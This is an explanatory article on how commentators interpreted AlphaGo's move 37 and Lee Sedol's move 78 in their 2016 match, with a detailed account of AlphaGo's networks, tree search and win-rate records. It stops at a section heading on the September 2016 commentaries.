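# How commentators explained AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78, and what AlphaGo computed

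## What happened in the two games, and who was explaining them?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four. AlphaGo's move 37 in game two and Lee's move 78 in game four, the one game he won, became famous. (Move numbers count both players' moves.) Professional players explained the two moves to large audiences, some within minutes and others months later. AlphaGo had produced its own estimates for each position, but very few of the people explaining the moves could see them.

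### The rules and some vocabulary

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black starts. A player typically has about 200 moves to choose from, according to Physics World. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed. The opponent captures a stone, or a chain of touching stones of one colour, by filling the last empty intersection next to it along the lines. A chain with only one such intersection left is in *atari*. If a group encloses two separate empty points, the opponent can never fill both, so the group is safe. A surrounded group that cannot do this has to connect to friendly stones outside or it dies. At the end, whoever controls more of the board wins.

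A *ko* is a position in which two players could capture and recapture one stone forever. The rules prevent this by forbidding immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it. *Aji*, Japanese for "taste", is the latent weakness or possibility that remains in a position nobody has played out. Stones that look dead may revive once a player adds another stone nearby, and a wall that looks solid may break under pressure. Strong players often leave aji alone until they can get the most from it.

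Much of the opening is a trade between territory and influence. Territory is area that a player has more or less fenced off. Influence is strength facing the open board, which scores no points yet but helps in later fights and may become territory. Corners and sides are the easiest places to fence off because the edge of the board already acts as a wall. Counting the edge as the first line, a stone on the third line secures the strip beneath it fairly well, while a stone on the fourth line gives up some of that security for more influence in the centre. A stone on the second line encloses too little to be worth an early move, and a stone on the fifth line usually leaves the opponent room to settle beneath it. Players therefore place most opening stones on the third and fourth lines.

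A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the side away from the edge, to press it down. The target is usually on the third line. In game four, for example, AlphaGo's move 47 pressed on a third-line White stone from the fourth line. When the target is on the fourth line, the attacking stone has to go on the fifth, and the defender can take a strip of territory one row deeper. That extra row made move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, seem to give up a lot of territory. A *wedge* is a stone placed between two enemy stones to split them.

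### The match

Google DeepMind (2016) published the terms on 22 February. Lee and AlphaGo played under Chinese rules, with no head start for either side, for a prize of one million dollars. White received 7.5 points to make up for moving second; the half point ruled out a tie. Each player had two hours per game and then three periods of 60 seconds. A player in overtime used up a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move, and could lose the game by overrunning the last one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones.

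| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

All five games ended in resignation, so nobody counted a final score. The program did not change between games. According to a participant in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a developer said during the game-two broadcast that one version would play the whole match.

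### Where the two moves stand on the board

Go players name each point by a column letter and a row number. The columns run from A to T, left to right, skipping I, and the rows are numbered from the bottom. Counting the right edge, T, as the first line, R is the third line, Q the fourth and P the fifth.

In game two White's move 36 went to Q11, on the fourth line. AlphaGo's move 37 went to P10, one column further from the edge and one row lower, which makes it a shoulder hit on the fifth line. The game record is clear on this, and it is worth checking, because the web page *Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* puts the move at K10. That is the exact centre of the board, six columns from the stone that move 37 was pressing. (AlphaGo did play K10 in game four, as its reply to move 78.)

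By then Lee held the lower right corner and had stones on the right side at R14 and Q14. His stone at Q11, between the corner and those stones, claimed most of the right side as territory. AlphaGo had the upper right corner and a loose chain of positions along the bottom. A Black stone at P10 would keep White low on the right side and face the centre, where it could work with the Black stones below. In *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, traced the preparation back to move 13, which AlphaGo played at the top when professionals would first have extended along the bottom, and to move 15, a threat to cut that players usually save for much later. AlphaGo added the missing stone at the bottom with move 29. Kierulf thought the shoulder hit made these moves work together, and noted that Black ended up with ten points of territory in the area. Lee replied by pushing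 up at P11, AlphaGo extended to O10, and Lee moved out towards the centre at N12.

Game four began with the same eleven moves as game two, and AlphaGo again had Black. Lee took the corners and sides while AlphaGo built influence. By move 77, AlphaGo had outlined a very large territory across the top and centre, with walls to the left and right and a thinner line of stones along the lower side. A few White stones were stranded inside. If the outline held, those stones would die and the middle of the board would become Black's territory. Lee needed to break out, and he could use the aji (latent possibilities) in Black's lower line to do it.

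Lee played move 78 at L11, one step diagonally from the centre point. The opening diagram of apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from the day of the game, shows the stone between Black's stones at K11 and M11. AlphaGo answered at K10, directly below K11. White's central group later escaped, and Black lost what had looked like its territory. Players began arguing the same day about whether that loss was avoidable.

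### The commentators

DeepMind ran the official English broadcast on its own YouTube channel. Michael Redmond, an American and the only Western professional to have reached 9 dan, the top rank, analysed the games, and Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, co-hosted. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) gives a peak of 99,896 viewers for the first game and more than 80,000 for the second. Many of them had presumably never seen a Go board before that week.

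Four Korean professionals took turns commentating: Yoo Changhyuk, Kim Sungryong and Song Taegon, all 9 dan, and Lee Hyunwook, 8 dan. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, quotes Yoo after game two and Song after game four, so their comments are the Korean verdicts closest to the two moves.

The American Go Association offered a second English stream for strong players. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match* (2016) reports that Kim Myungwan, another 9 dan, analyzed variations there with Andrew Jackson, who said they wanted to go deeper than a broadcast for newcomers could. The professional Cho Hyeyeon replaced Kim for game three, and Lee Hajin, a professional known online as Haylee, joined Kim for game four. In the first two games, the stream started about an hour after play began.

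An Younggil, 8 dan, wrote up the games for the website Go Game Guru with its editor, David Ormerod. An had a little more time than the broadcasters, and he kept posting variations in the site's comments after the article was published. In China, Gu Li and Ke Jie, both 9 dan and among the world's strongest players, commented on the first game for Tencent and LeTV. Google estimated that tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams.

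Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion when he lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015, and he then worked with DeepMind. He was the lowest-ranked professional in this group, and the one who later got to study AlphaGo's data.

### What the commentators could see

Commentators in March 2016 had only the moves, the clocks and their own reading of the board. Other programs could not help much, since the strongest, Zen and Crazy Stone, had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. Commentators also could not learn anything from the manner of Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones. In emeraldemon's thread, one participant reported that a few professionals thought Huang's manner might mislead Lee, because in game one he had smacked down, with visible excitement, a stone that they considered poor.

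DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's win rate, its running estimate of its chance of winning. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched game one in a private room with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) wrote that about three hours into the game, Hassabis handed his phone round to Google executives, who smiled. The technical team was following AlphaGo's evaluation, which was not public, and Silver whispered that it was looking good. Near the end, Redmond was still telling viewers that the game was very close. Hassabis shook his head, and then Lee resigned.

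The same thing happened in game two. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had been high from the midway point, while the professionals could not tell who was ahead. But according to the British Go Association, he also admitted that his own team had doubts late in the game because the commentators kept changing their minds. The team could see AlphaGo's estimate, but in March 2016 nobody had much experience of how far to trust it.

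The commentators did get some information from the AlphaGo team. Hassabis talked to the press and posted remarks on Twitter. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that senior members of the team went over the key points with Redmond after game four and again at breakfast the next morning. The team members were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake themselves. Anything Redmond said about move 78 after those conversations may draw on them, which is a reason to keep his live reactions separate from his later ones.

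In September 2016, six months after the match, DeepMind published fuller commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, with analysis by Gu Li and a third professional, Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016) noted in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that these included AlphaGo's assessments from during play. For example, the game-five instalment of *Challenge Match* (2016), by Fan, Gu and Zhou, gives AlphaGo's win rate at six points, rising from 56% at move 26 to 92% at move 144, and shows continuations that AlphaGo favoured over the moves Lee chose. Fan does not specify whether the percentages come from the value network alone (the neural network that estimates who will win from a given position) or from AlphaGo's whole search. He also warns that AlphaGo might have departed from one continuation, which contradicted nearly every published commentary, if the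 position had actually arisen.

Fan checked the data and found that the win rate had barely moved when a group of AlphaGo's stones died at moves 58 and 59 of game five. The loss had at first looked like a serious blunder.

Most of what Fan and colleagues wrote, though, is their own explanation of why moves were good. Fan admired AlphaGo's move 40 in that game because, he explained, a single stone loosely joined several distant groups and began to spin an "invisible web" around the centre. A Go player can follow that explanation and learn from it, but Fan gives no figure from AlphaGo with it.

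## How did AlphaGo choose a move, and what numbers did that leave behind?

AlphaGo explored a very large number of possible continuations, then played the move it had tried most often. Two neural networks guided this search. The policy network gave every legal move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in January 2016, two months before the match with Lee. The version that played Lee worked in much the same way, but DeepMind never published as full an account of it.

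### How DeepMind trained the networks

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the output fits a set of examples. For the policy network, DeepMind took 28.4 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are strong amateur ranks. It trained the network to give a higher probability to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, the network that AlphaGo used gave the human's move the highest probability 55.4% of the time.

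The *prior* of a move is the probability that the policy network gives it before any search. Because of the network's training, a prior roughly predicts how often strong amateurs would play the move. A move with a low prior is unusual but not necessarily bad.

DeepMind then copied the policy network and trained the copy in games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. After 10,000 batches of 128 games, which took a day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

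AlphaGo's search nevertheless used the original network, because it produced a stronger program. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably" because humans pick a varied range of promising moves, while self-play training optimizes for the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare, so if the policy network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong move, the search will be slow to find a better one.

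DeepMind used the stronger copy mainly to train the value network. It first tried training the network on complete human games, but this failed because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then switched to about 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

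Each of those games began with moves from the human-imitating policy network, continued with one random legal move, and finished with the self-play copy playing both sides. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move. It therefore estimates who would win if the copy finished the game for both sides without looking ahead. When the result depends on a sequence that the copy usually misses, the training examples would often have had the wrong winner.

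The output runs from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. Zero means an even game, and 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 60%. Training did not take the margin of victory into account, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty.

AlphaGo had a second, cruder way to judge a position, called a *rollout*, which was a fast simulated game played to the end and scored. A simple pattern-matching program chose the moves for both sides, taking about two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network. The program matched human moves 24.2% of the time, according to the paper. A participant in wineandgolover's 2016 forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* reported that Huang said in a talk that June that this figure was a misprint for 30%.

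A rollout gives an exact score, but the game it scores is badly played. *AlphaGo*, a page of course notes from the University of Alberta, describes a common flaw in such simulations. When the side that should win has only one narrow path to victory, random play tends to miss it, and the wrong side wins the simulated game.

Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it and playing the variants against each other at five seconds a move. The full program on one machine was rated 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Without the value network the rating fell to 2,416, and without rollouts to 2,177. Replacing the policy network with a simple pattern-matcher lowered the rating most, to 2,077. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1,517.

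### One decision, step by step

The search builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. For every move *a* from a position *s*, AlphaGo stores three main numbers: the prior P(s,a); the visit count N(s,a), which is how many times the search has tried the move; and Q(s,a), the average evaluation of the positions that move led to. One pass through the tree is called a *simulation*.

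A simulation starts at the root and works its way down. At each position AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a)

where

u(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries the move. The constant *c*, which was 5 in the published version, sets how much the bonus counts.

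An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose there are only two moves. Move A has a prior of 40%, and its average stays at 0.1, which is a win rate of 55%. Move B has a prior of 0.1%, and the search has not tried it yet. The 2016 paper starts every move with zero visits but gives no average for an untried one, so the example uses 0, which means an even game. That value comes from a later program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

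After 100 simulations, all of them through A, move A scores about 0.30 and B only 0.05. As the simulations continue, A's bonus shrinks and B's grows with the total number of simulations, so the search first tries B after roughly 1,050. If the result is good, B's average rises and the search tries it more often. After a bad result, the search doesn't return to B for a long time. If B's prior were ten times smaller, the search would first try it after about 48,000 simulations.

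So a low prior delays the search from trying a move but does not rule the move out. Every simulation passes through the root, so 48,000 simulations is not many there. Several moves deeper, the simulations are divided among a great many positions, and an unusual reply may never get one. The same human-imitating network also sets the priors for the opponent's replies, so AlphaGo initially focused on the replies that strong amateurs would be likely to choose.

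AlphaGo also adjusted the priors with a *softmax temperature* of 0.67, which controls how widely probability is spread over the moves. By the usual convention, a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest moves. But Silver and colleagues write the number as a superscript on the probability, and if that is an exponent, it spreads probability more evenly. A raw probability of one in a thousand would fall to about one in 30,000 on the first reading and rise to about one in 100 on the second, before AlphaGo rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. It is unclear from the paper which reading is correct. When someone quotes a prior, it helps to know whether it is the network's raw output or the adjusted number that the search used.

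The descent ends at a *leaf*, a position at the edge of the tree. AlphaGo evaluates it in both of the available ways and mixes the results:

leaf value = (1 − λ) × value network output + λ × rollout result

The rollout result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The mixing weight λ was 0.5, so the value network and the rollout each counted for half. Suppose the value network gives 0.2. The leaf value is then 0.6 if the rollout ends in a win and −0.4 if it ends in a loss. A single rollout is therefore very noisy, and the estimate becomes useful only as AlphaGo averages many of them. In tests, the even mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one method.

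AlphaGo then updates every move on the path it followed, working back to the root. It adds one visit to each move's count and includes the new evaluation in the move's average, switching the sign for the other player's moves because what is good for Black is bad for White. (In practice, AlphaGo keeps separate totals for the value network and the rollouts and combines the two averages afterwards.) The next simulation starts from the root with the updated numbers.

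Once the search has tried a move at the edge of the tree more than about 40 times, AlphaGo adds the resulting position to the tree and queues it for the policy network. A quick pattern-matcher supplies temporary priors until the network has evaluated the position. AlphaGo adjusts the threshold as it runs so that positions don't join the queue faster than the hardware can process them.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move at the root with the highest visit count. It uses visits rather than the average value because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck. The most-visited move usually has the highest average too, since the search keeps returning to moves that do well. If it doesn't, AlphaGo searches for longer. AlphaGo resigns when even its best move has an average below −0.8, which corresponds to a win rate of 10%.

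After playing a move, AlphaGo keeps the part of the search tree below that move and continues searching during the opponent's turn. Once the opponent replies, it keeps only the branch for that reply. The more it has already searched that branch, the more results it can reuse when choosing its next move.

Okun, reporting on a talk that David Silver gave in China in May 2017, wrote that the match version of AlphaGo searched 100,000 moves a second, to a depth of about 50 moves. Fan and colleagues noted that AlphaGo had used 63 minutes for its first 53 moves in game five, a little over 70 seconds each. These figures suggest that it searched about seven million positions per decision, not counting its search while Lee's clock was running.

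### What was different in the match version

The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero contains the most specific published account of the program that played Lee. It calls that program "similar in most regards" to the one that beat Fan Hui and lists a few differences.

| | Version that beat Fan Hui | Match version |
|---|---|---|
| Number inside DeepMind | v13 | v18 |
| Width of the networks (filters per layer) | 192 | 256 |
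| Games used to train the value network | Self-play policy network, without search | Fast games by AlphaGo itself, over several rounds |
| Chips for the neural networks | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs |
| Rating at five seconds a move | 3,144 | 3,739 |
| c, λ and softmax temperature | 5, 0.5 and 0.67 | Not published |

The change to the value network probably matters most for moves 37 and 78. In the match version, the network learned from the results of games in which both sides searched before moving. DeepMind repeated this several times, using each improved network to produce better games for training the next. The network's estimates therefore reflected stronger play than the 2016 paper describes, although the training games were still fast, and the play in them was much weaker than AlphaGo's with a full minute to search.

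The policy network was larger and trained for longer, but it still learned from human games. According to Okun, Silver said that both the Fan Hui version and the match version had trained on many games by skilled human players, and that only the later version, AlphaGo Master, learned from self-play alone. (According to the 2017 paper, Master's training also began with human data.) So it still makes sense to read the match version's priors as forecasts of human play.

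TPUs are chips that Google designed for running neural networks, and GPUs are graphics processors that do the same job more slowly. Google Cloud said in a 2016 blog post that TPUs let AlphaGo search faster and further ahead against Lee. In his June 2016 talk, Huang put AlphaGo's overall improvement over the version that played Fan Hui at three to four handicap stones, and Silver later put it at three. Silver added that a handicap between two versions of AlphaGo may not carry over to games against humans.

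The search settings changed too. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned them automatically, by testing combinations of settings in self-play and using the results to pick the next combination. This produced values "very different" from those the team had set by hand. In two rounds before the match with Lee, the tuned program won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the same version with its old settings. For the match, DeepMind also tuned how AlphaGo divided its time between moves. With the tuned schedule, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds a move.

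By the time of the match, *c* may therefore no longer have been 5, and rollouts may no longer have counted for half. Chen and colleagues report that tuning gave the value network more and more weight as AlphaGo developed. They also describe a formula that changed the weight during a game, relying more on the value network early, when it judged the whole board better, and more on rollouts towards the end, when they became accurate. The two weights were nearly equal around move 150. They do not say whether the match version used this formula. If it did, the value network counted for more at moves 37 and 78 than late in the game.

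DeepMind has not released the match version's networks, so nobody outside the company can run it on the positions from Seoul. Even DeepMind could not reproduce a search exactly, because AlphaGo rotates or reflects the board at random before each network evaluation and runs many simulations at once, in an order that varies. A second search of the same position would give somewhat different counts, so the numbers logged during the game are better evidence of how AlphaGo chose its move than any later run would be.

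### What a decision leaves behind

Silver and colleagues published a fairly full record of one decision, from an informal game against Fan Hui, in six diagrams of the same position. One shows the value network's estimate for each possible move, and another shows the priors. Two show each move's average evaluation after the search, one using only the value network and the other using only rollouts. The fifth shows the share of simulations that went to each move, and the sixth shows the *principal variation*, the continuation the search visited most. Fan did not play the reply AlphaGo had predicted in that continuation, but he said after the game that he preferred it to his own.

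The priors show how ordinary a move was, as estimated by a network trained on human games. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives both famous moves a one-in-ten-thousand chance, which appears to be a prior. A prior helps explain why the search reached a move early or late, but it doesn't include the results of that search.

The value network estimates who is winning after each move before any search of the replies, and its estimate can change a great deal once the search looks at them. A win rate from the whole search combines evaluations of many later positions and normally includes rollouts, so two quoted percentages for the same position may differ without either being a mistake. If the value network and the rollouts give very different averages, one of AlphaGo's two ways of judging the position has gone wrong.

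Visit counts explain AlphaGo's choice most directly, because it plays the move with the most visits. They explain more when compared with the priors. If a move had a high prior and got the most visits, both imitation of human play and the search results favored it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If a move had a very low prior and still got the most visits, the evaluations must have outweighed the prior. To see which alternatives it beat, one would also need the other candidates' visit counts and average evaluations.

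The principal variation is the easiest of these records for a Go player to read, because it is a sequence of moves on a board. It can show the continuation AlphaGo predicted, and so what an odd-looking move might have been setting up. But the search could produce a different sequence at the next move, and the later moves in the sequence are based on far fewer simulations than the first.

DeepMind has released much less than this for the games against Lee. The University of Alberta notes link to charts Silver showed of AlphaGo's confidence during the five games, and they list a few win rates from game three, rising from 59% at move 28 to 84% at move 84. The rest of what DeepMind released is in Fan's commentaries. These records are good evidence of when AlphaGo's estimate changed, but weaker evidence of why it preferred one move to another, because explaining a preference requires the numbers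 for both moves.

Even a complete record would contain no explanation in words. The networks' input consists of facts about the stones, such as their colour, how many empty points adjoin each chain and how recently each stone was played, along with the outcomes of some simple capturing sequences. It does not include territory, influence or aji. The networks may well have learned something that corresponds to these ideas, but AlphaGo does not store it under those names. It also does not report how many points a move is worth. Rollouts could have supplied a map of who was likely to own each part of the board, and the Alberta notes describe one that the program Zen produced in a game later in 2016. Silver and colleagues do not list such a map among the statistics for AlphaGo's search.

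Commentators have to supply these ideas themselves, as Fan did for game five. When AlphaGo chose a quiet move at 100 instead of defending its territory in the centre, he wrote that such solid play could only mean that AlphaGo was very optimistic. The win rates he gives, 84% at move 90 and 86% at move 106, confirm that AlphaGo rated its chances highly. Fan himself inferred that this explained the solid play. His inference is sensible, since AlphaGo's training rewarded winning and ignored the margin, but a high win rate would have been just as compatible with a sharper move.

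## How did commentators judge move 37 at first, and how did they explain it later?

Commentators had to judge move 37 without seeing any of AlphaGo's figures for it, and at first it looked like an error. By the evening some of them were praising AlphaGo's play as beautiful, and over the next ten years people also called move 37 creative and said it decided the game. Part of this praise is about Go, such as claims that the stone worked together with distant stones or limited White's territory on the right side. Strong players and programs can check these claims on a board. The rest is about AlphaGo, such as claims that it had a creative idea or saw far ahead, and whether those are true depends on how the program chose the move.

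### The first reactions

AlphaGo played the shoulder hit towards the end of the game's first hour. On DeepMind's English broadcast, Redmond placed the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, because he suspected a transmission error. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who was watching, wrote before game three in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Redmond had called P7 a "more normal move". A stone there would have supported Black's group at the lower right and prepared a move to R8, inside the area White was claiming. Regan himself first thought the shoulder hit looked like a beginner's move, since White could reply at Q10 and secure the whole right side.

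Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, made for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, reports that one of the commentators double-checked his screens and said, "I think we're seeing an original move". Calling the move original did not commit him to a view on whether it was good.

The Chinese reaction comes at third hand. A participant in emeraldemon's thread on game two had read comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. They had supposedly called it the work of a 4- or 5-dan professional, well below their own level. The participant asked whether this was the shoulder hit, and the replies assumed it was, without confirming it. One reply defended the move, expecting that Takemiya, a Japanese 9-dan known for building enormous centres, would approve because he had pressed opponents down from as high as the sixth line. This is only one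 amateur's opinion, but it is a useful check on the later claim that no experienced human would have considered such a move.

English-language accounts record little of what the Korean commentators said at the time. Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) quotes the Korea Herald, which reported that the "unconventional move" made Lee leave his seat. That report describes Lee's reaction rather than the commentators' judgment, and it is probably wrong, as explained below.

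The American Go Association's stream was due to start an hour into the game, so the shoulder hit was probably already on the board when Kim Myungwan first saw it. According to a participant in the same thread, Kim was saying around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko at the top. Viewers later remembered him praising a different AlphaGo move, D14, on the far side of the board. In a comment on Redmond's 2020 video review of the game, *AlphaGo to Zero*, one viewer recalled Kim saying that if AlphaGo knew D14 worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance.

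The same viewer remembered that Takao Shinji, a leading Japanese professional, thought White came out clearly ahead in a fight at the lower left and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve there. These recollections come from years later, but they suggest that several of AlphaGo's moves puzzled or impressed professionals watching the game, and that the shoulder hit did not yet stand out from the others as much as it later did.

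Fan Hui changed his mind fastest. He told Cade Metz, a reporter for *Wired*, that he had found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 Black stones already on the board. (Some reports count only Black's moves and call move 37 AlphaGo's 19th.) "It's not a human move," Fan said, and he kept repeating the word "beautiful". He had spent five months playing against AlphaGo as DeepMind's adviser, so he had good reason to look for a purpose in a strange move. But he gave Metz this account after AlphaGo had won, when it was easier to be sure the move had a purpose.

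### Who called it a mistake, and where was Lee?

Retellings of the move often include the line "I thought it was a mistake". *Game 2 · Move 37*, the web page that puts the stone on the wrong point, credits it to Redmond. So does DevPulse's *Move 37*, which also wrongly states that Lee won game one and played Black in game two. Metz's report from Seoul suggests that the line was Garlock's. Metz quoted two commentators without naming them. The first, whom he described as a very talented Go player, called the move very surprising. The other then chuckled and said he had thought it was a mistake. Redmond was a 9-dan professional and Garlock a 3-dan amateur, so the first speaker was almost certainly Redmond and the second Garlock.

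In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) says that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Readers will naturally take this to mean a bad move, which fits the reported Chinese laughter better than it fits Redmond. Redmond suspected a transmission error, in which AlphaGo had chosen some other point and the wrong one had reached his screen. If he had instead called P10 a bad move, the later praise would have overturned a professional's verdict.

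Lee had left the room before AlphaGo played move 37, according to a participant in emeraldemon's thread who checked the video and cited the time in the recording, 43 minutes and 10 seconds. In the popular version, Lee sees the stone, turns pale and walks out. One of the commentators joked on air that Lee had to wash his face to recover, and a picture captioned "Face Washing Move" circulated on Facebook. The participant had posted the picture in the thread the day after the game, before checking the video and adding the correction. The correction is better evidence than the newspaper's account because it rests on the order of events in the recording, while the newspaper was guessing at Lee's motives.

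Lee's absence also had an ordinary explanation. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, includes a conversation before the match about a terrace where Lee could be alone.

Lee took about 15 minutes to answer, an eighth of his two hours, and he finished the game in overtime. Metz wrote that Lee spent nearly 15 minutes considering his reply, and Regan wrote that it used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. Lee's clock started when Huang placed AlphaGo's stone, so if Lee was still outside, some of those minutes passed before he had seen the move. Some retellings confuse his absence with the time he took to reply and say he was out of the room for the full 15 minutes.

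Regan thought the move had hurt Lee more as a person than as a player. He compared it with his own finding that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played about 200 rating points below his usual form against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Someone could test this for Lee by having a strong program grade his moves after move 37 and his moves in other games from the period with similar time limits. Even if he played worse than usual, it would be hard to separate the effect of move 37 from that of his loss the day before.

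### Explanations from the first two days

At the press conference, Lee spoke about the whole game. He said he had never felt he was leading, and he called AlphaGo's play near-perfect. Redmond also spoke about the whole game, and according to the British Go Association he said that AlphaGo had made "innovative and dangerous looking moves, but managed to make them work". Hassabis was more careful than he would be later and relied on the professionals' judgment. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as pleased that AlphaGo had played "surprising and beautiful moves, according to the commentators". *Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) reported the same day that he had also called the moves creative on Twitter.

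The first real explanation was that the stone tied AlphaGo's position together. Fan saw this after ten seconds, and Kierulf explained it in more detail that day, arguing that the shoulder hit justified AlphaGo's odd moves at 13 and 15. Kierulf had watched Redmond's and Kim's commentaries before writing, so his account was not entirely independent. One could test this explanation by taking the position before move 37, shifting one of the Black stones at the bottom or removing it along with a White stone of similar value, and using a strong program to compare P10 with the alternatives again. If P10 drops well behind, its value did depend on the stones at the bottom. If it remains the best move whatever changes there, it was simply a good move on the right side, and people read the link into the position afterwards.

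Such a test would not show that AlphaGo had planned the link at move 13. Kierulf did not quite say that it had, but his account can easily give that impression because it presents move 37 as making sense of the early moves. AlphaGo could have played 13 and 15 for other reasons and then, at move 37, found a good use for stones that were already there. To show a plan, one would need to find P10 in the principal variations from those earlier moves.

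A second explanation concerned how much territory the move gave up. Regan had expected Lee to take the fourth-line territory at once with Q10. Lee pushed up at P11 instead, which Regan took to mean that Lee needed to defend the stones further north, and in the closing stages AlphaGo forced White's territory on the right back by two rows. Lee therefore never got as much there as players who object to fifth-line shoulder hits usually assume. The final position alone cannot show whether move 37 gave up too much, because more than 170 moves came in between. A fairer test is to play out both Q10 and P11 from the position after move 37 and see whether White gets enough on the right side with either reply.

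An Younggil's commentary for Go Game Guru was less enthusiastic than most. He found the shoulder hit rare and intriguing, but he also admired Lee's answer and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Regan cited an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concluded that the move "did not win the game". The British Go Association reported that move 37 was "apparently the turning point", though the same short account describes the game as very even throughout.

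The phrase "turning point" is part of the problem, because no move in Go can create a win against perfect play. Go has no hidden information and no dice, and the half point in White's compensation rules out a tied score, so in any position one side is already winning if both play perfectly. That side can lose the win only by making a mistake. If the game turned from Lee to AlphaGo after move 37, Lee must have made an error somewhere, but the commentators did not agree on one, and Kim could hardly find any. A viewer of Redmond's 2020 review reported that when Lee went over the game afterwards, he first regretted playing E5 instead of F4 in the fight at the lower left. If that is right, Lee was not looking for the cause of his loss on the right side.

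One can still call the move a turning point in a looser sense, if it set problems that a human was likely to get wrong, or if every alternative would have left AlphaGo worse off. To support the second claim, a strong program would have to rate P10 clearly higher than P7 and the other normal moves. If the gap were small, AlphaGo could have played an ordinary move and kept much the same chances. The final result doesn't prove that the move was good, because AlphaGo also won game five after playing an exchange that cost it a group and that Fan called foolish from a human point of view.

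Redmond gave the fullest early account on 11 March, the rest day, in an interview with Garlock for the American Go E-Journal. AlphaGo's openings against Fan the previous October had not impressed him because they were too orthodox for Black, who has to make up for the points given to White. In game two he saw unconventional moves that gained speed and put pressure on Lee from the start, and the shoulder hit belonged to that style. He called the game "exquisite". But he also thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and his account attributes the win to what came after the shoulder hit, when Lee played a few slack moves and AlphaGo subtly built its advantage.

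Redmond then passed on what one of the programmers had told him. The programmer had looked in AlphaGo's files and found that the move had a probability of about one in ten thousand. Redmond said that the move lay on the edge of the search and that AlphaGo promoted it to first choice after analysing the variations. He admitted that he still did not really understand the mechanics, but his account matches the published design quite well. With the programmer's information, he was also the first commentator to explain the choice by something the program had done. His statement that AlphaGo can "think itself out of" its pattern-matching is a reasonable description of search overruling the policy network. The visit counts for P10 and the other candidate moves would confirm it.

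### The commentaries of September 2016

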